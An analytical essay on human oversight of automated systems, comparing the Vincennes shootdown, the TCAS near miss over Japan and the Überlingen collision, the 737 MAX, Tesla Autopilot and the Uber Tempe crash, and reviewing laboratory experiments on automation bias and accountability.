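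Rogers told his headquarters that he would fire at 20 nautical miles unless the aircraft turned away. The ship sent repeated radio warnings and got no answer. He held his fire when the aircraft reached 20 miles. In the half-minute before he decided to fire, he heard that it was descending towards the ship and gaining speed. He turned the firing key about seven minutes after the radar first picked up the aircraft, and less than four minutes after he learned of a possible threat.

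| | Aegis data | Crew's reports |
|---|---|---|
| Altitude | Climbing throughout, to 13,500 feet when the missiles hit | Descending, at 7,800 feet |
| Speed | About 385 knots at launch | 445 knots |
| IFF code | Mode III, 6760, which any aircraft might send | Mode II, 1100, associated with F-14s |

The operator called out a falling altitude, although his console must have shown it rising. The investigators never fully explained this. He may have read out the distance to the aircraft, which really was falling, or colleagues may have mistaken the distance for the altitude. Navy medical specialists suggested that he had become convinced the aircraft was an F-14 and unconsciously made the data fit that belief. Witnesses' memories were also unreliable. One supervisor remembered an altitude of 7,800 feet at a range of six miles, which matched the airliner's position 33 seconds after the missiles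 had hit it.

The F-14 code probably came from another aircraft. The operator had selected the airliner as it left Bandar Abbas, but his IFF device kept picking up signals from around the airfield for almost 90 seconds while the airliner moved away. Atmospheric conditions that day carried radio signals unusually far, so the device could have received a reply from a military aircraft on the ground.

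The Pentagon repeated the mistakes in its first public account. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate*, Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, said the aircraft was diving at more than 500 miles an hour outside the normal air corridor. Fogarty found that it was slower, climbing and inside the corridor.

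### Whether the crew overrode Aegis

An override is wrongful only if the rejected output was correct. Kahn and colleagues state that Aegis correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but Crowe contradicts this in his endorsement of the U.S. Department of Defense investigation. He wrote that nobody had ever advertised Aegis as able to identify an aircraft's type, which remained a matter for human judgment. The tapes support his account. They contain a climb, a speed and a code from which a person could have inferred an airliner, but no output identifying the aircraft as one and no recommendation to hold fire.

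There is also no sign that anyone saw the correct altitude and decided it was wrong. The captain was concentrating on the boats and relied on his air-defence adviser. The adviser relied on the operators' reports, although a glance at his own console would have shown the aircraft climbing. "I had no reason to doubt them," he told the investigators about his colleagues. The model in the previous section predicts wrongful overrides when people have no time to check, but here the check would have taken a second or two, and the crew overlooked the correct data rather than overriding it.

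The crew might still have done better by relying more on Aegis. The investigators thought that Rogers might not have fired if the ship's computer had been his only source of information. In that loose sense the crew under-used Aegis, which is probably what people mean when they cite the case as the opposite of Patriot.

Others cite the same accident, also with some justification, as an example of too much trust in Aegis. General George Crist, head of US Central Command, observed that once the crew had entered the aircraft into the system as an F-14, it became a "positive, authoritative identification". A person had made the mistake, but everyone else then read it on the screen. The admiral in charge of the task force agreed to the shot partly because he trusted Aegis, although he had no live data to check the ship's reports against.

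A third group blames the displays. The investigators found that Aegis worked as designed. However, the large screens in front of the captain could not show altitude in real time, and the IFF device did not automatically follow the aircraft the operator had selected. Fogarty recommended that the Navy look into changing both, and Crowe wanted a display that separated crucial information from the rest.

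The crew was also under stress and had never been in combat. One of the ship's guns had jammed, and a hard turn at 30 knots to aim another threw books and loose equipment around the control room. The captain had given his adviser the second job of reporting both fights to headquarters by radio, which the investigators thought made it harder for the adviser to assess the aircraft independently.

The frigate USS *Sides*, about 18 miles away, offers a rough comparison. It was in the same Navy task force and tracked the same aircraft, but it was not in the gun battle. One man aboard remembered judging the aircraft to be no threat when it was at 11,000 feet, and others remembered judging it to be a civilian flight. They were speaking after the event, and the aircraft was not heading for their ship. Even so, if the Navy's oversight doctrine had been the main cause, one would expect the *Sides*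 to have made the same mistake. The comparison suggests that the main cause was stress and workload, with the displays making errors harder to catch.

### Who expected blame, and for what

The blame that mattered most to captains in the Gulf was for losing a ship, and it had little to do with overriding a computer. After an Iraqi jet hit the USS *Stark* in May 1987, the Navy revised its rules of engagement to stress that captains had an unambiguous duty to protect their ships and did not have to wait to be shot at first. The written orders added that the fleet did not intend "to absorb a first attack". A captain could expect severe blame if he held his fire and lost his ship, but the rules would support him if he fired at an aircraft that ignored warnings.

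Expectations like these reduce the evidence a person needs before firing, whatever the computer shows. They would have the same effect on a Patriot crew who believed a missile was heading for them. This may explain why the two services, despite their supposedly opposite attitudes to automation, both mistakenly shot down aircraft that were no threat.

Crowe argued that the false F-14 report was not critical, because Rogers would have had to treat an "assumed hostile" aircraft in much the same way. He also doubted that the altitude report was decisive, whereas Crist thought it may have been pivotal. If Crowe was right, the rules and the circumstances led to the shot, and the accident had little to do with the oversight of Aegis.

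The treatment of the people involved does not fit the neat contrast between the services either. In the Navy's case, investigators found no negligent or culpable conduct, although the Navy is supposed to be the service that puts responsibility on the human. The Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon Admits Error in Downing Iranian Jet, Clears Captain, Crew* reported that one officer was faulted for not adequately verifying what he told the captain. A memorandum in the U.S. Department of Defense file shows that the Secretary of Defense also directed Central Command to withdraw an administrative censure. The board that wanted to reprimand an overseer belonged to the Army, the service that trusted the system. Penalties imposed afterwards cannot have caused the accidents, but they are some evidence of what each service was prepared to punish.

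### How much the comparison can bear

Kahn and colleagues quote a 1991 training manual as evidence of the Navy's doctrine. The manual dates from three years after the *Vincennes* accident, so it cannot show what the ship's crew had learned, and the Navy may have written its warnings about faulty IFF because of the accident. The manual also advises that crews must assume a contact is an enemy if time is short and no correct IFF reply arrives. This advice reflects scepticism about one piece of equipment, and it makes a mistaken shot more likely.

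Better evidence from the time shows that people had the authority to release weapons aboard the *Vincennes*. Rogers's standing orders of January 1988 gave it only to the captain and the tactical action officer, and Crowe's remark about human judgment supports this. It is much less clear whether the Navy had also taught the people aboard to distrust Aegis, and the admiral's confidence in the system suggests that not everyone distrusted it.

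The comparison rests on one Aegis shootdown and two Patriot shootdowns 15 years later. Like other accident records, these provide no error rates to compare, but the Fogarty investigation includes some information about uneventful cases. In the month before the Aegis shootdown, American ships in the region challenged 150 aircraft by radio, of which 125 were Iranian military aircraft and only two were airliners. Crews chose which aircraft to challenge, so the figures do not describe all the traffic, which included more than 1,000 commercial flights a week. But a sailor on the *Vincennes* had learned from experience that an aircraft worth challenging was usually military. A Patriot operator in 2003 was surrounded by thousands of friendly aircraft for every missile. The same readiness to believe in a threat would therefore have been justified far more often on the *Vincennes* than in a Patriot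 unit.

The services' doctrines also reflected the threats they faced, which makes it harder to attribute differences in their records to doctrine. The Army used automatic mode because ballistic missiles leave people so little time, and a navy facing the same missiles might have done the same. The crews' experience and the quality of the IFF equipment may also have differed. A change to the rules on collision warnings in airliners provides a better test of doctrine's effect. The closest equivalent in air defence is the Army's change of doctrine after 2003, but the Army introduced new supervision and training at the same time, so the effect of the doctrine is hard to isolate.

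## Collision warnings in aircraft and driver assistance in cars

Airliners carry a computer that detects nearby aircraft and issues instructions to climb or descend when a collision is close. For years the rules were unclear about what pilots should do if an air traffic controller ordered the opposite. Since November 2003, international rules have required pilots to follow the computer. The arrangement is almost the reverse in cars with driver assistance, where the car steers and brakes but the driver has to watch it constantly and is held responsible for any crash.

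### How TCAS issues its orders

The Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS) is an aircraft computer that works independently of controllers on the ground. It sends radio queries, and the transponders on nearby aircraft reply automatically. Every second, it uses the replies to calculate how soon each aircraft will reach its closest point and what the difference in altitude will be then.

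Germany's air accident investigators describe the sequence of TCAS warnings in BFU's *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004). At cruising height, TCAS issues a traffic advisory about 48 seconds before the two aircraft would be closest. A voice calls "traffic, traffic", and the pilots look for the other aircraft but do not yet manoeuvre. About 35 seconds before the closest point, TCAS issues a resolution advisory, an order such as "climb, climb". The pilot has five seconds to switch off the autopilot and start climbing or descending at 1,500 feet a minute. If that is not enough, TCAS calls for 2,500 feet a minute.

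When both aircraft have TCAS, the two computers exchange data so that one crew gets an order to climb and the other an order to descend. Neither crew hears the other's order. In 2001 and 2002, controllers learned of an order only if a pilot reported it by radio.

### The near miss over Japan

On 31 January 2001 a Japan Airlines Boeing 747 with 427 people aboard was climbing towards 39,000 feet after leaving Tokyo. A DC-10 of the same airline, with 250 people aboard, was about to cross its path at 37,000 feet. A trainee controller had forgotten about the DC-10. When an alarm appeared on the radar screen, the trainee mixed up the two aircraft and sent the 747 down. Japan's Aircraft and Railway Accidents Investigation Commission reconstructed what followed from the flight recorders and radio tapes:

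- **15:54:19.** Both crews have now had a traffic advisory.
- **15:54:27.** The trainee starts telling the 747 to descend to 35,000 feet.
- **15:54:35.** TCAS has ordered the DC-10 to descend and now orders the 747 to climb. The words "climb, climb, climb" are audible on the tape behind the 747 crew's reply to the controller.
- **15:54:43.** The 747 stops rising at about 37,200 feet and starts down. The DC-10 starts down in the same second.
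- **15:54:49.** TCAS orders the DC-10 to descend faster.
- **15:54:55.** The trainee's supervisor cuts in and orders "JAL957" to descend. There is no such flight in the area.
- **15:55:02.** The supervisor tells the 747 to climb, and gets no answer.
- **15:55:06.** TCAS orders the 747 to climb faster.
- **15:55:11.** The two aircraft pass each other.

In the last seconds the 747 dived and the DC-10's pilots pulled up. *Near collision over Yaizu* (2022), in the ACAS II Bulletin of the European air traffic organisation EUROCONTROL, estimates that the planes missed each other by 130 feet. Fullbrook (2002) gives 33 feet, which matches the 747 captain's report. The sudden manoeuvres injured 100 people on the 747, nine of them seriously. If the 747's pilots had followed TCAS, their plane would have been at 37,800 feet at the closest point, about 2,000 feet above the DC-10.

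The captain told the investigators that he had already begun to descend, and that he thought the controller had the whole traffic situation in view. He also feared that pulling up with the engines at low thrust would stall the aircraft. The recordings show that he had begun to reduce thrust about two seconds before the order to climb, but the 747 was still rising then and kept rising for eight more seconds. He could also see the DC-10 and judged that it was flying level. According to the ACAS II Bulletin, the investigators found it practically impossible to judge another aircraft's movement correctly by eye at that height and speed until the two aircraft are very close.

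### The Überlingen collision

Seventeen months later, on the night of 1 July 2002, a Russian Tupolev with 69 people aboard and a Boeing 757 cargo aircraft with two pilots were converging at 36,000 feet near Überlingen, in southern Germany. The controller responsible for both was in Zurich, working alone at two desks while a colleague rested. His managers had tolerated this practice for years. Maintenance work had disabled the main telephone system and the visual collision alarm on his screen. A controller in Karlsruhe noticed the danger two minutes before the collision and tried to phone Zurich, but could not get through.

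| Seconds before collision | Tupolev | Boeing |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | TCAS: "traffic, traffic" | TCAS: "traffic, traffic" |
| 43 | The controller begins an order to descend quickly to 35,000 feet | |
| 36 | TCAS orders a climb, just as the pilot pushes the nose down | TCAS orders a descent, and the captain obeys within two seconds |
| 33 | The copilot says that TCAS wants a climb. The commander answers: "He is guiding us down" | |
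| 29 | The controller repeats the order, and the crew accept it | |
| 22 | | TCAS orders a faster descent |
| 19 | The controller reports traffic to the right, but the Boeing is to the left | |
| 13 | | The crew report a "TCAS descent", which the controller does not hear |
| 8 | TCAS orders a faster climb, and the copilot points this out again | |
| 0 | The aircraft collide at 34,890 feet | |

All 71 people died. The BFU calculated that the controller should have given his order at least a minute earlier. Once the Tupolev started to descend, he thought he had solved the problem and turned to a third aircraft at his other desk.

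The version of TCAS on both aircraft could reverse its orders if a crew went the wrong way, but only once the aircraft were more than 100 feet apart in the new direction. The two aircraft descended almost level with each other, so the orders were never reversed.

The BFU could not establish why the Tupolev's commander followed the controller rather than TCAS. He may have had high expectations of controllers, or doubted that TCAS allowed him to deviate from a controller's instruction. He may also not have known that TCAS would normally be giving the other crew the opposite order. The copilot seems to have understood the system better, but he had no official duties on that flight and did not insist.

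Russia objected to part of this account in a statement that the German investigators printed in their appendices, *Reconstruction of flightpath of B757-200 and TU154M according to radardata*. It argued that the Tupolev crew could not have climbed, because they were already at 35,500 feet and the controller had told them of traffic above them at 36,000. The TCAS data show that the Tupolev was still at about 36,000 feet when the first order to climb came, and reached 35,500 some 20 seconds later. Russia's argument may explain why the crew did not change their minds, but not why they first decided against climbing. Switzerland pointed to a simulation in which the first pair of TCAS orders kept the aircraft safely apart if both crews followed them accurately.

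### What the manuals said

The investigators in both countries collected the written instructions that applied, or might have applied, when TCAS and a controller disagreed.

| Document | Instruction to pilots |
|---|---|
| Operating procedures of the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) | Use "best judgement and full authority" to resolve the conflict |
| ICAO's technical annex | Avoid any manoeuvre opposite to a TCAS order |
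| TCAS manufacturer's guide | TCAS is a "backup" to air traffic control, but follow its orders unless invoking emergency authority |
| Tupolev manual | Controllers' instructions are among the most important protections against collision; TCAS is additional; never manoeuvre against it |
| Japan Airlines manual | Obey TCAS at once unless the pilot considers it unsafe |
| US aviation authority's advice | Do not manoeuvre against a TCAS order because of a controller's instruction |
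| European authorities' training leaflet | Follow TCAS |

The American and European texts were clear, but they had no legal force over the aircraft at Überlingen. The crew could not have followed the Tupolev manual in full that night, because it gave priority to the controller's instruction but also prohibited the manoeuvre the controller had ordered. A table elsewhere in the manual described the response to a TCAS order as a recommendation.

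The crews' training also differed. The Boeing's pilots had practised TCAS orders in a simulator. The Tupolev's operator had no simulator with TCAS, and Russia did not require the system on domestic flights, so the Tupolev's two pilots had little experience with it. But unequal training cannot fully explain such refusals, because the two Japan Airlines crews had the same general operations manual and only one obeyed. In both encounters, the crew that disobeyed was the one a controller had told to do the opposite.

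Both refusals were wrongful overrides, because TCAS was right each time. There is little sign that fear of blame caused them. The manufacturer's guide warned that "fear of later scrutiny by authorities" might make crews slow to obey, as the second half of the two-part claim describes. But Japanese guidance already assured pilots that disobeying a controller in order to follow TCAS would not break aviation law, and the 747 captain did not mention punishment among his reasons. A simpler explanation is that the pilots had conflicting instructions from TCAS and a human controller, and chose to obey the human.

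### Why obedience suits this task

The Japanese investigators asked ICAO to give TCAS orders precedence over controllers' orders. The BFU made a similar request in October 2002, three months after the Überlingen collision, and ICAO amended its rules the following year. According to the ACAS II Bulletin, pilots must follow a TCAS order even if it conflicts with a controller's or they believe they can see the other aircraft. They may decline if obeying would clearly endanger the aircraft, but they must never manoeuvre in the opposite direction. Under these rules, the 747 captain could have declined to climb if he feared a stall, but he could not have descended.

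The rule makes sense because a crew has no time to check a TCAS order and no better evidence to check it against. A clerk who doubts an invoice can phone the supplier in a few minutes, but a pilot who asks the controller to confirm a TCAS order uses up the seconds in which following it would have worked.

The two possible mistakes also differ greatly in how much harm they do. Obeying a false order usually means an unnecessary climb or descent of a few hundred feet, with a gentle change of pitch, while refusing a correct one can destroy two aircraft. If a collision is 1,000 times as bad as an unnecessary manoeuvre, a crew should override only when more than 99.9% sure that TCAS is wrong. A threshold that high would be dangerous for a Patriot crew, because obeying a false order can kill the people in a friendly aircraft.

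The strongest reason is that the orders come in pairs. Suppose two aircraft start at the same height, and each has 30 seconds to move at 1,500 feet a minute. Ignoring the time needed to build up speed, they end up this far apart:

| | Other crew obeys | Other crew stays level | Other crew does the opposite |
|---|---|---|---|
| **This crew obeys** | 1,500 feet | 750 feet | 0 feet |
| **This crew does the opposite** | 0 feet | 750 feet | 1,500 feet |

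If two crews both did the opposite of what TCAS ordered, they would be as safe as if both had obeyed. Doing the opposite is dangerous because the other crew is probably obeying. Obeying is the better choice for any crew that thinks the other is more likely to obey than to do the opposite, and a rule that binds everyone gives it good reason to think so. The BFU likewise wrote that TCAS makes sense only if crews everywhere comply.

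This also limits what the rule can achieve on its own. The pilots of the DC-10 and the Boeing 757 promptly obeyed their orders, which took them towards aircraft whose crews had not obeyed theirs. A controller who does not know about the orders can still contradict them, so the BFU also asked ICAO to develop an automatic link that would show the orders on controllers' screens.

Two of the four crews in these encounters disobeyed their TCAS orders, but measuring how often pilots comply would require recordings of all such orders, including the many that nobody investigates. EUROCONTROL was still reminding pilots of the rule in 2022, so it evidently did not take compliance for granted. Nobody could credit a fall in collisions to the rule alone, because the software also improved. The current version can reverse its orders in encounters like the Japanese one, which the older version could not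 do.

The same rule would not have helped the pilots of two Boeing 737 MAX airliners that crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. The aircraft had new software, called MCAS, that pushed the nose down when a sensor indicated that the aircraft was close to stalling. It relied on one sensor at a time, and on both flights that sensor gave a false reading. The software pushed the nose down repeatedly while the pilots tried to raise it.

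TCAS leaves the flying to the pilots, so a crew can decline an order by doing nothing. MCAS moved the aircraft itself, and the crew had to recognise the fault and switch off the correct motor in time. Boeing had left MCAS out of the pilots' manual, so the first crew were fighting a system they had not been told about. After the first crash, Boeing reminded pilots of the procedure for cutting power to the motor. The second crew did cut the power, but at high speed they could not move the controls back by hand. Both crews had formal authority over the aircraft throughout, but the first lacked the knowledge to use it and the second lacked the physical means.

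### Tesla drivers and the duty to watch

Tesla's Autopilot keeps a car in its lane and at a set speed. Engineers class it as Level 2 on a scale of driving automation that runs from 0 to 5, so the human is still driving. The driver must watch the road the whole time and is responsible for what the car does, even if Autopilot fails. On paper, this is close to the opposite of the TCAS rule, because the driver has full authority over the system.

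The crash record shows many Tesla drivers who did not take the wheel when they should have. If sole blame made people override too readily, we would expect them to take it too often. Kahn and colleagues report that the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration examined nearly 1,000 crashes and found at least 13 in which people died and foreseeable misuse by the driver appeared to play a part. The agency concluded that Autopilot's design was "not sufficient to maintain drivers' engagement". These are mostly omission errors, in which the driver was not watching the road and either got no warning from the car or had stopped responding to its warnings.

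Drivers who know the system well can still stop paying attention. Shortly before the first fatal American crash involving Autopilot, in 2016, Tesla's then president, Jon McNeill, tried the system. He wrote in an email that he had missed exits "because I was immersed in emails or calls", and admitted that this was not a recommended use.

Drivers look away partly because blame, though severe, is unlikely. Suppose that in any minute of driving there is one chance in 100,000 that Autopilot will make an error only an attentive driver can catch, and that the penalty to the driver for a crash is 10,000 units. Looking away for a minute then carries an expected penalty of 0.1. If a minute of close attention to an uneventful road feels as bad as a penalty of 0.3, the driver will look away. Nobody asks the driver to account for the thousands of minutes in which nothing happened. Real drivers surely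 don't make this calculation, but they learn from each uneventful trip that looking away did no harm.

Drivers may also misjudge the risk. They often learn what the car can do by using it, or from the notes that come with a software update, and no exam is required. One study that Kahn and colleagues cite found that people who had first used a more capable system carried their trust over to other systems. Tesla also sold a more advanced package under the name "Full Self-Driving Capability", although it too required the driver to keep watching. The instructions made customers responsible for everything, while the name suggested that the car could manage alone. Tesla is therefore an imperfect test of how sole blame affects drivers, since some had also come to see the system as the authority.

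In December 2023 Tesla recalled two million cars by sending them a software update. The update made warnings more prominent and added checks when the driver switched on Autosteer, the part of Autopilot that steers. It also suspended drivers from using Autosteer if they repeatedly failed to pay attention. Unlike blame for a crash, this penalty is small, comes soon, and can apply even when the trip ends safely.

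It is not clear how well the changes worked. Kahn and colleagues note that the update came with no training and that drivers could ignore its written instructions. In April 2024 the regulator opened a new investigation into whether the recall was adequate.

We cannot tell from crash files how often drivers take the wheel from a car that was steering correctly, so such overrides could still be common among Tesla drivers. The files do show that holding one person responsible for everything is not enough to keep that person watchful.

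### The test car in Tempe

Unlike private drivers, Rafaela Vasquez had agreed to be a professional monitor. She worked for Uber as the operator of a self-driving test car, sitting behind the wheel to take over if the car made a mistake. On the night of 18 March 2018, in Tempe, Arizona, the car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across the road.

The National Transportation Safety Board found that the car's sensors had detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact, but the software kept changing its classification of her and never identified her as a pedestrian. Uber had designed the system to delay emergency braking for one second in case the alarm was false, and had disabled the car's factory-fitted emergency braking while its own software was driving. A television programme was streaming on Vasquez's phone, and she had been looking down until about a second before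 the impact.

The Board concluded that an attentive operator could probably have avoided the collision or reduced its severity. It also criticised Uber for supervising its operators poorly and doing too little about the complacency that comes from watching automation. Some months before the crash, the company had cut the crew of each test car from two people to one. The second person had mainly recorded data, but would also have noticed an operator watching a phone.

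In 2019 prosecutors decided there was no basis for charging Uber. In 2020 they charged Vasquez with negligent homicide. She pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation.

Like the Tesla drivers, the Uber operator in the Tempe crash, who would bear the blame, relied too much on the system. Uber's operators had a duty to watch and could lose their jobs if they didn't, so her crash is harder to attribute to a misleading product name. This is only one crash, though, and some of her colleagues may have intervened more often than they needed to.

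### Do these people fit the moral crumple zone?

Elish's term "moral crumple zone" applies only if a person lacked real control and took more of the blame than the little control they had warranted.

Vasquez fits the second condition better than the first. She alone faced criminal charges, although investigators had found serious faults in the company's software and management. But she could see the road and had a working brake and steering wheel, with several seconds to use them. She arguably could not stay alert in such a dull job, which Sterz and colleagues would count as a lack of self-control. By their standard, she is closer to a crumple zone than she would be if only the physical controls mattered. Still, she chose to stream a programme, and the dullness of the job does not fully excuse that.

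The jury in a civil case against Tesla divided the blame more evenly. In April 2019 a Tesla on Autopilot ran through a junction in Key Largo, Florida, and hit a parked car, killing Naibel Benavides, who was standing beside it. The driver had reached down for a dropped phone. His foot was on the accelerator, and Tesla argued that this had overridden the car's speed control. In August 2025 the federal jury assigned 67% of the fault to the driver and 33% to Tesla. It set compensation at $129 million, of which Tesla's share was about $43 million, and ordered the company to pay another $200 million as punishment.

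The jury still assigned the driver most of the fault, and on the facts he had a good deal of control. But he did not shield the manufacturer from blame, as a crumple zone would. Bearing a third of the blame also gives the manufacturer a reason to prevent the next crash. A driver can only try to pay attention, but the manufacturer can change when the system switches on, where it operates and how it checks that someone is watching. However, one jury's verdict does not bind other courts, and this one came six years after the crash, too late to influence how anyone drove in the meantime.

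The two aviation cases ended differently. In Japan, police investigated the trainee controller, the supervisor and the 747 captain who had gone against TCAS instructions, but prosecutors charged only the two controllers. A court acquitted them in 2006, a higher court convicted them in 2008, and the Supreme Court upheld their suspended prison sentences in 2010. The controllers had made a clear mistake, though neither could see the instructions TCAS was giving the pilots.

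A man who lost his wife and two children in the Überlingen collision later killed the Zurich controller at the controller's home. In 2007 a Swiss court convicted four employees of the air traffic company, three of them managers, of negligent homicide.

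## Experiments on accountability and reliance on automation

Researchers can't isolate the effect of accountability using accident records, because the crews, pilots and drivers in them also differed in equipment, training and workload. In a laboratory, researchers can give everyone the same task and the same faulty machine, and vary only what people have to answer for. But most participants are students or people recruited online, and nobody gets hurt when they make a mistake.

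### Students who left responsibility to the aid

In Skitka's simulated flight task, students with the automated aid missed 41% of the events it failed to announce and followed 65% of its wrong directives. Of the 39 students whose commission errors Skitka analysed, only one followed none of the six wrong directives, and nine followed all of them.

Afterwards, the students rated how strongly they agreed that the aid had allowed them to "off-load responsibility" for parts of the task. Those who agreed more strongly had made more errors. The correlation was 0.44 for omission errors and 0.66 for commission errors, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect one. This fits the idea that people over-trust a machine when they feel it has taken over part of their job. But students who had followed the aid throughout for some other reason would probably have agreed too. The students were also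 not following a doctrine that encouraged them to hand over responsibility, since their instructions said that the gauges were more dependable than the aid.

Students who thought the aid gave more wrong directives made fewer errors of both kinds. Skitka concludes the opposite in the text, that those who considered the aid most reliable made the fewest errors, but the negative correlations in her table don't support this.

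The experiment did not separately count the times students wrongly overrode the aid. On the 88 events where the aid was right, students with the aid gave a wrong response or none about five times on average. Some of these may have been deliberate refusals, but a student who missed a gauge while busy with the joystick would have scored the same.

Skitka then tested whether a second person would help. Of another 144 students, 48 worked alone and 96 worked in pairs, as pilot and co-pilot. Both members of a pair knew they were responsible for monitoring. The second person made no significant difference to either kind of error. Across all the groups, students made an average of 1.85 omission errors and 3.25 commission errors, out of six opportunities for each. Perhaps each member of a pair counted on the other to look, as in the earlier model with two reviewers. Or the co-pilots may have been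 busy, since they also had 75 multiplication problems to work through.

The same experiment compared three kinds of training:

| What the students learned | Average commission errors, out of six |
|---|---|
| They could check the aid's directives | 3.84 |
| They must check every directive | 3.31 |
| They must check every directive, and people tend to over-rely on such aids in two specific ways | 2.59 |

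Only the third group did significantly better than the others. Adding the word "Verify" to each directive on the screen had no effect, and none of the training reduced omission errors. Skitka gives no figures for correct directives, so the third group may also have rejected more of them.

### Warnings about errors and reminders of responsibility

*Check the box!* (Kupfer, Prassl and colleagues, 2023) reports a hiring experiment in which explaining what can go wrong also worked better than telling people they were responsible. Participants used a dashboard with an AI system's recommendations to choose which job applicants should go through to the next stage. One group read general information about the system, another learned that it could make errors, and a third learned that they themselves were responsible for the decision. The group that knew about errors checked the applicants' data more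 intensively, but the group that read about its responsibility did not, which surprised the researchers.

In the model from earlier, a warning about errors raises p, the overseer's estimate of the chance that the system is wrong. A reminder of responsibility is meant to raise A, the expected penalty for accepting a wrong output, but a sentence in the instructions doesn't make discovery more likely or the penalty worse. The result is therefore weak evidence about accountability in the full sense, where somebody will ask for a justification. It does suggest that an organisation can't create accountability just by mentioning it in the manual.

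If a warning raises p above the system's true error rate, overseers who can't check the outputs will reject more correct ones. Kupfer and colleagues measured decision quality by how many suitable applicants people selected. Accepting bad recommendations and rejecting good ones could both lower that number, so it can't show whether the warning led people to reject good recommendations. People who checked more did choose better applicants, but this correlation across participants doesn't prove that the warning improved anyone's choices.

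### Expecting to justify one's decisions

In a 2000 study, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick returned to automation bias, this time making students accountable for different aspects of their performance. Those accountable for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions made fewer omission and commission errors. It makes sense that what students had to justify mattered, because a student who has to justify something else, such as a quick response, gains nothing by stopping to look at the gauges. These results concern over-trust and don't show whether the same students also rejected more correct directives.

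The effect was harder to find in professionals. *Decision Making In A High-Tech World* (Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, 1996) described parallel experiments on students and commercial pilots. In both, participants who felt accountable for how they used the automation were more likely to check it and made fewer errors. But the pilots' experiment was designed to compare pilots who had been made accountable with pilots who had not, and the full results, published in 1998, showed no significant difference between the two groups. The link appeared only when the researchers later sorted the pilots by how accountable they said they felt.

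That correlation is weaker evidence than a difference between the original groups would have been. Random assignment should make groups alike in everything except the treatment, but pilots who feel accountable may also be more conscientious than their colleagues. Conscientiousness could make them both feel more accountable and check more, without one causing the other. Pilots who remembered checking may also have concluded from this that they must have felt accountable. Their memories weren't very reliable, because pilots in the experiment tended to "remember" expected cues that had not been there. And researchers who try new ways of dividing their data after the main comparison fails are more likely to find a difference by chance.

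Accountability could still matter in a cockpit despite the failure of the main comparison. Airline pilots already answer to their employer and the aviation authorities, and their own lives are at stake on every real flight, so an experimenter who asks them to justify themselves may add very little. As with the students, the reported errors are omission and commission errors, so we don't know how often the pilots wrongly overrode the automation.

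In *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance*, Shah and Bliss (2017) had 52 undergraduates do a simulated combat identification task with an aid that was either 60% or 80% reliable, and made some of the students accountable. Among students who were not accountable, those with the less reliable aid made more identification errors, but this difference disappeared among accountable students. If the students were divided evenly, each of the four groups had only 13. The result also combines all identification errors. In combat, these include shooting at friends and failing to recognise enemies, and a person could make either error by following the aid when it was wrong or overriding it when it was right. The total may therefore include wrongful overrides, but it doesn't show whether accountability made them more or less common.

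In *Can Accountability be Instilled, in the Absence of an Authority Figure*, Wilkins (2019) found only two published studies of accountability and automation, one by Skitka, Mosier and Burdick and one by Shah and Bliss. He noted that an authority figure was present in past research, which could have made participants more compliant. In his own experiment, 40 people played a game in which they could share resources with a computer agent. Half expected to be interviewed about their decisions afterwards, and the other half believed that nobody was collecting data.

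The two groups differed significantly in how much they shared and in both players' scores. *Accountability Increases Resource Sharing*, which describes an experiment of the same size and design, adds that the accountable participants shared more and took more time. Nobody in the game received advice that was right or wrong, so there was nothing to override. The groups in Wilkins's experiment did not differ significantly in how prepared they felt to justify their decisions. The instruction therefore changed behaviour without clearly changing how accountable people felt, whereas the pilots' behaviour had followed how accountable they felt and not the instruction. Questionnaires may measure felt accountability poorly, or 40 people may have been too few to show the difference.

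### Responsibility without a choice

In *Don't blame me*, Faas and colleagues asked what makes overseers feel responsible. In their experiment, 274 people watched ten videos of a delivery drone that ran into trouble, such as bad weather. Each time, they had up to seven seconds to choose an action or reject all of them. The screen listed six actions, but a simulated AI system greyed out those it classed as unsafe, which left different groups with six, four, two or one to choose from. The correct action remained available in the first nine situations, but in the tenth, every action led to a crash.

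People with only one available action felt less responsible for the crash than people with two, four or six, whose ratings did not differ significantly from each other. All the groups held the system's developer about equally responsible. People with one option also made the fastest and most accurate decisions.

Participants seldom rejected all the available actions. The paper gives the number of such rejections as 50 in one place and 44 in another, out of about 2,800 decisions. For participants with a single option, rejecting it in the first nine situations was a wrongful override, because the option was correct. That group rejected it 22 times, but the paper doesn't give the number of rejections in the tenth situation, when the option was wrong.

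A system whose overseer can only press one button comes close to making the final decision, so this experiment bears on the first half of the claim. In *Automation and Accountability in Decision Support System Interface Design*, which discusses mainly military systems, Cummings similarly warned that users' sense of responsibility may weaken if they see an interface as a legitimate authority. Neither work shows that a weaker sense of responsibility leads to more errors. Faas and colleagues measured it after the last decision and gave participants no further task in which they could have become careless.

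### Paying people to be right

Several experiments use money to raise the cost of a mistake, instead of asking participants to justify their decisions. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments with 3,132 people. Participants were asked six difficult questions about visual details in films, such as the colour of a team's uniform, and could always decline to answer. The researchers chose details that a language model trained mostly on text was unlikely to know, and the model they used was nearly always wrong.

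In three of the experiments, some people gained 10 cents for each correct answer and lost 10 cents for each wrong one, while declining cost nothing. The second of these three, with 843 people, displayed this rule beside every question:

| | Declined to answer | Answered correctly |
|---|---|---|
| No AI, no money at stake | 32% | 28% |
| No AI, money at stake | 41% | 27% |
| AI available, no money at stake | 2% | 11% |
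| AI available, money at stake | 8% | 16% |

When money was at stake, people with access to the AI asked for its advice on 4.53 of the six questions on average, compared with 5.27 when it was not. They also answered more questions correctly. But the payments removed only a small part of the effect. Under the payment rule, the average participant with AI advice would have lost about 36 cents over the six questions, and the average participant without it about 3 cents. The pattern was much the same in the next experiment, where the advice appeared whether people wanted it or not.

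With these payments, a wrong answer cost participants the same whether it came from the AI or from their own memory, so they were rewarded for accuracy in general and had no special reason to distrust the AI. The AI gave almost no correct advice, so the experiments could not measure how often participants wrongly overrode it, and a participant who ignored it out of prejudice would have done very well.

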